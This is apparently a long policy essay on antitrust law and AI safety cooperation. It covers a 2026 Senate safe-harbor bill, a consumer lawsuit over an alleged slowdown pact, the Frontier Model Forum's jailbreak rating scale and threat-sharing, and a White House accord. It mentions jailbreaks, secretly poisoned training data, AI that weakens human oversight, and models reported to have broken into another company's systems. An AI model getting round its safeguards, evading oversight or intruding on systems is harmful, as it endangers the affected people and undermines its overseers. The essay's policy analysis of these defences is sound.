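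The bylaws also forbid members from using the Forum to promote their own products or to "restrict or impede" those of other members. Taken literally, this would rule out much of the Forum's work. The 398-day limit, for example, ended the two-year certificate. The clause makes more sense as a ban on rules aimed at particular competitors. A limit that applies equally to every authority is easier to defend than one that happens to exclude a single rival's product.

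The FIDO Alliance relies more on keeping its standards voluntary and its patent licences open to outsiders. The alliance says every member signs the same agreement, so a founder can't negotiate better terms than a newcomer at the same membership level. Its *Code of Conduct* commits the organisation and its members to obey applicable laws and has a section on honesty and fair competition. These arrangements give a rival much less to complain about than a rule that browsers enforce. Certification is more legally sensitive, because some business customers insist on it and a company that fails the tests could lose sales.

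### Protection for standards bodies in the US and the EU

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to judge standards bodies' standard-setting under the rule of reason, not the per se rule. If a body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its work within the time allowed, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times as much.

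The statute protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. It covers only bodies whose procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. It excludes exchanges of price and cost information that are not reasonably needed to develop a standard, and agreements to fix prices or divide markets. The CA/Browser Forum would fit these terms poorly, because it claims to have no association status and its bylaws contain no general right of appeal. Even if it qualified, a plaintiff would be more likely to sue members such as Google or DigiCert than the Forum itself, which has no bank account.

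European law starts from a similar position, in Article 101 of the EU treaty. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard will normally not restrict competition if any affected competitor can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and outsiders can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The FIDO Alliance comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The CA/Browser Forum has more difficulty meeting the third, because root programs make compliance compulsory in practice. Failing a condition does not make an agreement unlawful, but the companies then have to assess its actual effects.

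EU law also has a written test under which an agreement that restricts competition can still be legal. The agreement must improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. The 2023 guidelines apply this test to sustainability agreements, such as a joint decision to stop selling a polluting product. European companies therefore have a clearer legal basis than American ones for arguing that a social benefit outweighs a loss of competition, but they must still show that consumers in the affected market share in that benefit.

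### Five acts in order of risk

The cases and statutes suggest a rough order of legal risk for five things that competitors might do in the name of security.

| What rivals do together | Usual risk in the US | What raises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share a software flaw | Low | Adding prices, customer names or product plans |
| Set a voluntary minimum | Fairly low | Pressing others to comply, or aiming the rule at one rival |
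| Certify products | Moderate | Vague criteria, or letting competitors judge the results |
| Exclude a firm | High | Control over something that the firm needs to compete |
| Delay their products | Very high | A broad delay with no end date |

Telling a competitor about a flaw in shared software rarely affects how the two companies compete, and it lets both fix the flaw sooner. A voluntary minimum security standard limits competition slightly, because firms may stop trying to exceed it, though any of them still can. Certification becomes an antitrust risk when customers won't buy a product without a seal and rivals have a say in who gets it, as *Radiant Burners* and *Hydrolevel* show.

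Dina Kallay, a Justice Department official, has warned that standards groups can raise antitrust concerns without discussing prices. In June 2025, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's client memo *DOJ Antitrust Division Warns About Product Fixing Risk*, she expressed concern about "product-fixing", in which competitors agree to stop competing over the types of product they sell or the features they offer. She said it might happen in private consortia and standards bodies, but distinguished it from proper standard-setting, which falls under the rule of reason. A maximum certificate lifetime is an agreement on a product feature, so its defenders need to make the technical case for it and show that certificate authorities can still compete by offering something better.

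A joint delay is riskier because it reduces what customers can buy, and courts have long treated plain agreements to restrict output much like price-fixing. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without a court ruling on whether they had broken the law. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million over an agreement with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the agreement.

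Those agreements held back safety or environmental technology, while AI companies that delayed a dangerous model would say they were promoting safety. The difference matters morally, but under *Professional Engineers* a US court would give it little weight. Regulators also distrust companies' stated reasons for a delay, because companies can present a delay that saves them money as prudence.

### What the agencies have told companies

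American companies once had similar doubts about sharing information on cyberattacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said jointly that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, companies remained uncertain, partly because a statement about how two agencies intend to enforce the law doesn't bind private plaintiffs. In December 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which provides that private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging certain threat information, or helping each other, for cybersecurity purposes. The law was temporary, and it lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 before Congress revived it.

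According to Just Security, the 2015 law changed little about what companies could legally do but made the rules far clearer. The law deals with conventional cyber threats, so a company could use it to share the signs of a break-in. It is less clear whether the law would cover discussing a model's ability to help design a biological weapon.

In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The guidelines, published in 2000, explained how the agencies assessed joint projects and said that they would rarely challenge most kinds of collaboration if the members together had no more than a fifth of the market. The FTC's commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the guidelines. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, dissented.

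In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines. Several groups, including the research organisation RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, urged the agencies to cover work on AI security. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model to copy that model's abilities. The agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security published its article, after a bill on the subject was introduced in July. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November.

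Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but an answer often takes months. That may be acceptable for a new certification programme, but it is too slow to help researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw in several companies' models.

### The 2026 bill, clause by clause

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a safe harbor for work on AI security. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six kinds of risk:

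- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by entities they control
- substantial help in making or using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it, control it or shut it down
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of these dangers
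- security weaknesses that create one of these dangers or that serve one of the four countries

The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about these risks in good faith and only for security purposes. Recipients would have to use the information for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce these risks. Before starting, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure. The companies would not need the department's approval or have to wait for an answer. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

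Suppose three developers find that their next models could help someone design a dangerous virus, and agree to delay releasing them for 60 days. They send the notice and begin the delay, and a customer sues. The protection is an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove that it applies. They would need to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. An email in which an executive welcomed two more months of sales for the old model could badly damage their case.

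If the companies proved their purpose, the customer would lose, however much harm the delay had done. The court would not weigh that harm against the gain in safety or directly consider whether 30 days would have been enough. But a delay much longer than the danger required would be evidence of another motive.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the delay if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay, though sincere, would probably increase the covered risks overall. That could happen if a foreign developer used the time to catch up. Harm to consumers would not be enough to stop the delay if the companies had proved their case.

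### A bar on boycotts that covers half the bill

The press release from Senator Jim Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), states that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts. The bill's text is narrower, providing that the clause on sharing information shall not be read to permit these practices. The clause on joint delays has no such limit.

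The omission probably matters little for price-fixing. An agreement on subscription prices does not limit the release or use of AI, and the companies could hardly prove that security was its only purpose. The omission matters more for boycotts. If three developers agreed to stop supplying their models to a start-up because they suspected it of passing answers to a Chinese company, they could describe this as a joint limit on the "use" of AI and claim protection under the delay clause. They would still have to prove that security was the agreement's only purpose, but the start-up could not rely on the explicit bar on boycotts.

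The drafters may have avoided a broad list of prohibited conduct because a joint delay is itself an agreement to supply less, and such a list might have removed the protection they wanted to give. They could still have barred price-fixing and the exclusion of named competitors without affecting a delay that applied to all the parties. The equivalent bar in the 2015 cybersecurity law applies to the whole statute and has a longer list, which includes exchanges of customer lists and information about future competitive planning.

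The sponsors also said little about delays when they introduced the bill, even though it would let competitors agree to stop training a model. The one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists only sharing information and assistance as things companies could do, though it mentions that they must notify the Justice Department before coordinated action. The press release refers to coordinating "defensive measures".

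### The case for an exemption

Supporters argue that companies are failing to cooperate against threats that no single company can handle. Schiff's office cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Each developer sees only the accounts that attack its own service. If developers compared network addresses and patterns of behaviour, they could recognise an attacker sooner.

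The most direct evidence of a chilling effect is testimony by Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, quoted in Just Security. He said that antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Employees of leading developers have also said at off-the-record events that company lawyers hold back cooperation.

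This evidence comes largely from people who want an exemption, and a company can cite legal risk when it doesn't want to help a rival. The Just Security article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. Its authors have an interest too, since they developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. The claim is still plausible, because an in-house lawyer who approves a conversation gets little credit if it goes well and much of the blame if it leads to a lawsuit.

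Supporters of joint delays argue that restricting a powerful new model to trusted partners works only if all the leading developers do it. If a competitor releases a similar model to everyone, foreign laboratories can copy that one instead. Similarly, several companies might be willing to give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before release, but each would fear losing customers by doing so alone. This resembles the economic model in which the weakest firm sets the level of protection.

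The 2015 law is a good precedent for sharing information, and supporters from Google to the Heritage Foundation praised the bill mainly for that. It is a much weaker precedent for joint delays, because it did not allow competitors to agree on when to release their products.

### The case against it

Opposition grew in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Three days later, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the regulation could protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

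His objection depends on both the agreement and regulation. If the four leading companies merely agreed to slow down, a fifth company would have a chance to catch up. The leaders would gain a lasting advantage only if regulation also held back the fifth, for example through testing requirements that a start-up couldn't afford.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar charge from the administration, that AI companies were seeking an exemption to protect themselves from competition. According to Law360, the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

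Critics of the technology industry objected too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves, calling self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). She wanted Congress to help regulate AI.

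Antitrust experts were more sympathetic to cooperation but mostly opposed an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel whether competing AI firms should have special protection if they agreed to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that existing law was good enough but guidance from the agencies would help. One contributor pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that Congress could write a sensible exemption for every case. At least one thought explicit coordination did require an exemption or guidance.

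The panel disagreed about how the law treats safety. One contributor thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that courts would then have to weigh lost competition against added safety, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. The second view seems stronger for joint delays, whose main benefit is safety, and this makes it harder to argue that existing law is enough. If the Supreme Court has ruled out the companies' best defence, a statement from the agencies can't restore it in a private lawsuit. Only Congress can. Congress could also require the delay itself, so that the companies would not need to agree on one.

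Most of the evidence that companies need help concerns sharing information, whereas the objections are mostly about slowing down. Ferguson, Hawley and the Chamber's panel either were not asked about or did not address a law that would protect only the exchange of threat information. Congress could pass that part of the bill without the part on delays.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes them as paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini who want to represent all such subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so customers get less for their money.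 They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. On the day Amodei published his essay, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind responded in support. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They describe the alleged deal as one to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*).

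The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The Supreme Court drew the same line in *Allied Tube*, where the law protected lobbying but not an arrangement among competitors. The plaintiffs also do not allege that the safety fears are fake. Under *Professional Engineers* they don't need to, because a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is no defence.

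Proving an agreement will be harder. Competitors can make an unlawful agreement in public and without signing anything, but saying that the industry ought to slow down is not a promise to do so. The weeks of talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may help the plaintiffs more than the essay does. Talks about testing methods would look like ordinary standard-setting, but the companies would be in much more trouble if they discussed release dates or the pace of training. The plaintiffs also have to show that customers lost something, which means estimating how good the products would have been without the alleged agreement.

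Using Amodei's request as evidence could discourage other companies from publicly asking for legal clarity. The waiver he requested would have restrained the Justice Department and the FTC, but it would not have stopped four subscribers from suing.

As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the claims, and the bill does not appear to have become law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies earlier in the year in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and if the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

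## The Frontier Model Forum compared with the two consortia

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is much smaller than the CA/Browser Forum or the FIDO Alliance. Its six members compete to build the most capable AI models. The FMF publishes advice, but no gatekeeper enforces it and members are free to ignore it. It also runs a confidential channel through which members can warn one another of dangers.

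### Members, money and decisions

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the FMF in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor the Chinese developers are members. Just Security notes that no start-up or smaller company is a member either.

A member of the Frontier Model Forum must be able to develop a frontier model or deploy one at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. If the best of those older models scores 60 on a set of tests and the newest model on the market scores 80, a developer whose model scores 65 would qualify. SpaceXAI could probably meet this condition.

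Applicants also need a record of taking safety seriously. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, as it stood in 2024, requires a company to publish guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks of its models, and to show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. The company must also support outside research and help fund the FMF for at least three years. These conditions keep out careless developers, the ones a shared rule most needs to reach. An AI developer can avoid the conditions by not applying, whereas a certificate authority must meet the Baseline Requirements even if it stays out of the CA/Browser Forum.

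The FMF is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations, though it says it does no lobbying. Its members fund it through fees. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six firms split the 2025 revenue equally, each paid $500,000, a small sum for companies of their size.

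Chris Meserole, the executive director, runs the FMF under a board with one representative from each firm. Four of the six board members listed in the annual report worked in policy or public affairs. The report gives no voting rule, so an outsider can't tell whether four firms could adopt something the other two opposed, or whether each firm has a veto. By contrast, the CA/Browser Forum publishes its voting thresholds and every member's vote. According to the FMF's *Our purpose*, it planned at its launch to have an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but the annual report doesn't list one.

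### Advice without a penalty

Much of the FMF's published work deals with frontier AI frameworks, which are policies in which a developer explains how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Four technical reports cover how to assess those abilities, set risk thresholds, choose safeguards and bring in outside assessors. Shorter briefs deal with particular dangers. One from May 2025 describes an emerging consensus on when a model's knowledge of biology may call for further tests or stronger safeguards.

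The FMF presents this work as best practice, not as obligations. Its July 2024 brief on security, for example, describes how firms currently protect their models. The membership conditions are its closest equivalent to binding rules, but neither they nor the annual report provides for regular audits, penalties or expulsion. Even Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, required firms to assess their own progress against its codes every year.

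The FMF is also young. The CA/Browser Forum took six years to adopt its first Baseline Requirements, and it recommended linters before it required them. Advice that several firms have tried can later become a rule if someone can enforce it.

The FMF's newest product is a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score each one on four points:

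- how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities
- how wide a range of abilities it unlocks
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

A prompt that anyone can paste in to get working attack code should therefore rate far above a trick that takes an expert several days and produces little that is useful. Executives from every member except Meta praised the scale in the announcement. The FMF still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

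A common scale would help companies decide what to fix first. But the announcement sets no deadline for fixing even the worst jailbreak, whereas a certificate authority has 24 hours to revoke a certificate with a serious fault.

### What members share in private

On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement on sharing information, which all its members had signed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as voluntary and open only to members. It covers three kinds of information:

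- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks or training data that someone has secretly tampered with.
- *Threats* are attempts to break into or manipulate a model. A firm might pass on details of the likely attacker and the method.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon or acting without human control.

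The FMF had already tried this informally. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the FMF made sure researchers at the other firms heard about them.

Firms may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. If OpenAI shared a jailbreak, Google could test its own model against it, generate training data to fix the vulnerability or set up monitoring to catch people using it. Google could not use the information to make its model more attractive to customers. This limit protects the firm that shares and helps members answer accusations of exchanging commercial secrets.

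In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, questions that an honest researcher or an attacker might ask. Three months later, the FMF added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

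Neither account gives an example of a flaw that a firm fixed because of a rival's warning. Both also leave out how many warnings each firm sent and how quickly the others acted on them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether all six firms contribute or whether one or two send most of the warnings while the others free-ride.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous, and the FMF argues that firms will share less if they fear that sharing could lead to a regulatory penalty or a lawsuit, or help a competitor. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies the authorities of a serious event. But publishing the number of warnings from each member would not help an attacker, and it would show whether the agreement works.

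Members are better placed to notice free-riding than the public is. As in the six-firm example, that may be enough to keep them cooperating, because rivals may share less with a firm that never sends a warning. This pressure doesn't work on non-members, which have never received any shared information and so can't lose it. The FMF plans to try sharing with some of them, starting with other frontier developers.

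### Detecting distillation and countering it

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, shows the channel's uses and limits. Developers often legitimately distill their own models, but American companies object when a rival distills theirs through accounts that break their terms of service.

Accusations against Chinese developers go back to January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that DeepSeek had copied parts of ChatGPT. Just Security cites testimony from Meserole that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. His estimate doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of other causes.

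On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation. Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute that focuses on national security, treated this as a plan the companies had announced. Both reports seem at odds with Meserole's later testimony that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

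The two accounts can both be true, because detecting distillation and countering it are different activities. Suppose Anthropic notices 500 accounts that send similar questions from the same few networks. It could give OpenAI and Google the network addresses, a description of the pattern, and hashes of the questions, which are short codes computed from the text that let another firm recognise an identical question without seeing the original. Each company would then search its own records and decide whether to close any accounts. That would be sharing information to detect distillation, as Bloomberg Law described.

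Countering it together would go further. The companies might agree to refuse the same customers, demand the same proof of identity, or limit new models to trusted partners for the first few months. But a joint refusal to serve a customer could look like a boycott, and a joint limit on releases could look like an agreement to restrict output.

The line between the two isn't always clear. FDD notes that even detection could involve user data or information companies use to set prices, which the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity did not clearly protect. This may be why Meserole described talks about identification as cautious. The April report is probably right that a channel existed, but its headline about the companies uniting to "combat" copying suggests more than he later described.

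Browser makers could each point to public evidence when they blocked eMudhra's intermediates. AI developers could also act separately after a private warning, but a customer they cut off would find it harder to check whether they had decided independently. In July 2025, the US government planned its own centre for sharing information about AI threats, but according to FDD, it still had no timetable for opening it by February 2026.

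### The three bodies side by side

| | CA/Browser Forum | FIDO Alliance | Frontier Model Forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who votes | Certificate authorities and browser makers, in separate classes | Working groups on drafts, then the board | A board with one person per firm; no published voting rule |
| Who can exclude a violator | Each root program | Nobody for websites; the alliance can refuse to certify a product | Nobody outside the FMF; it publishes no procedure for expulsion |
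| How breaches become visible | Public logs, scans, audits and incident reports | Product tests, and what visitors see on a website | Mostly through companies' own disclosures |
| Who can use the output without joining | Anyone, and authorities have to | Anyone, with free patent licences | Anyone for published advice; members only for shared warnings |
| Can a machine test the rule? | Largely for a certificate's contents, but not for how the authority checked its customer | Largely for products, but not for account recovery | Only in part, because most of the advice calls for judgement |

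The FMF is formally more like the FIDO Alliance, because both rely on companies choosing to adopt their work. But companies have a practical reason to follow a sign-in standard, since products that ignore it generally won't work with those that follow it. AI safety rules lack this incentive, because a model works just as well for a paying customer if its developer skipped a test for biological dangers, and other people would bear most of the harm. In this respect AI developers are closer to certificate authorities, which needed browser makers to enforce the rules.

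This doesn't apply to everything the FMF does. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own model usually wants to fix it, and a common scale for jailbreaks, like any shared standard, becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. The FMF has made its clearest progress in these two areas. It hasn't published a rule that would delay a profitable release, which would be a much harder test.

Even a gatekeeper would struggle to enforce much of the Forum's current advice. A certificate is a small public file, and two people who run the same linter on it get the same result. An AI model is usually available only through its developer's service, which doesn't show outsiders how the developer trained the model or what its staff are doing with the next one. The model's answers also depend on how testers word their questions and whether the safeguards are switched on.

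Some tests are already fairly standard. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund set up by the FMF's founders and several philanthropists, supported a virology test with 322 questions. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it even if they have no ties to the FMF. A machine could mark the answers, but people would still have to decide which score makes a model too dangerous to release. A developer could dispute that threshold, whereas a certificate authority cannot dispute that a field is missing from a certificate.

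### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a second set of voluntary commitments, a short document, at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

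The accord calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This includes making sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
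3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. This is close to the FMF's first task, but the FMF has no role in the terms Mascellino reports. The signatories and the FMF's members overlap only partly.

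| Company | FMF member | Signed the accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Nvidia, xAI (SpaceXAI) | No | Yes |

The accord therefore brings in the most prominent American developer outside the FMF without requiring it to meet the FMF's membership conditions. It could also let companies choose between two sets of standards, as in Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping. The accord's signatories could use their regular meetings to set standards that compete with the FMF's, or to adopt the FMF's work.

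The accord goes further than the FMF's membership conditions by calling for outside auditors. But Duball found no announced means of enforcement, and Trump called the document "morally binding". Mascellino doesn't specify who would choose the auditors, what standard they would apply or whether the public would see their findings. An audit with no clear standard could resemble Responsible Care's audits, which checked management systems but not pollution.

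The signatories disagree about how much the document achieves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", a phrase Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also used. The text leaves open whether the commitments will later become law.

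Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about governance unanswered.

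### Who could act as a gatekeeper for AI

A gatekeeper for AI would have to control something that developers can't do without. It would also need to find out when a developer had broken a rule, and be willing to act even if that cost it money.

Cloud providers control the computing power that many developers rent. Losing access to it could stop a company from training or running its models, a penalty about as severe as distrust is for a certificate authority. But the main providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, develop AI models themselves and have invested in other developers, so they would be judging their competitors and their own investments. This conflict of interest is sharper than the one Google has as both browser maker and certificate authority. The threat of losing cloud access would also mean little to Google or Meta, which run their own data centres, so it would mainly affect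 smaller companies.

Large customers have a milder form of power. Some businesses already demand FIDO certification when they buy sign-in products, and a bank could refuse to buy from an AI developer that had not passed an outside audit. Such pressure should work best for faults that hurt the customer, such as a model leaking the bank's data. A bank has less reason to reject the best model on the market over the risk that a stranger might use it to design a virus.

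Insurers would have a financial reason to inspect developers closely and could charge careless ones more. But they would have few past losses on which to base prices, and the worst disasters could cost more than any policy would cover. Also, a developer needs insurance only if it expects to pay for the harm it causes. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If courts make developers pay in such cases, insurers will have more influence, and developers will have more reason to be careful even without insurers.

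Governments have the strongest powers, and the US government has already used some of them. Just Security reports that the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days because of concerns about their abilities. OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced agreements in May 2026 to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Unlike a cloud provider, a government doesn't sell a competing model, and it can act against a company that has never joined a consortium.

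Even so, the Trump administration has been reluctant to take on the role. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because of their complexity, although the accord he had just signed relies on outside auditors. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. That is a fair reason to avoid writing detailed technical rules into law, but it matters less if the law names a body that can update the rules, as the CA/Browser Forum does for certificates.

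Secrecy is a further problem. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government was not publishing its rules for frontier models and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. Browser makers have faced complaints about how they judge certificate authorities, but they publish their policies, so an authority can find out in advance what they expect. A small AI developer that can't read the government's rules can't prepare for them or check whether its larger rivals are treated more leniently.
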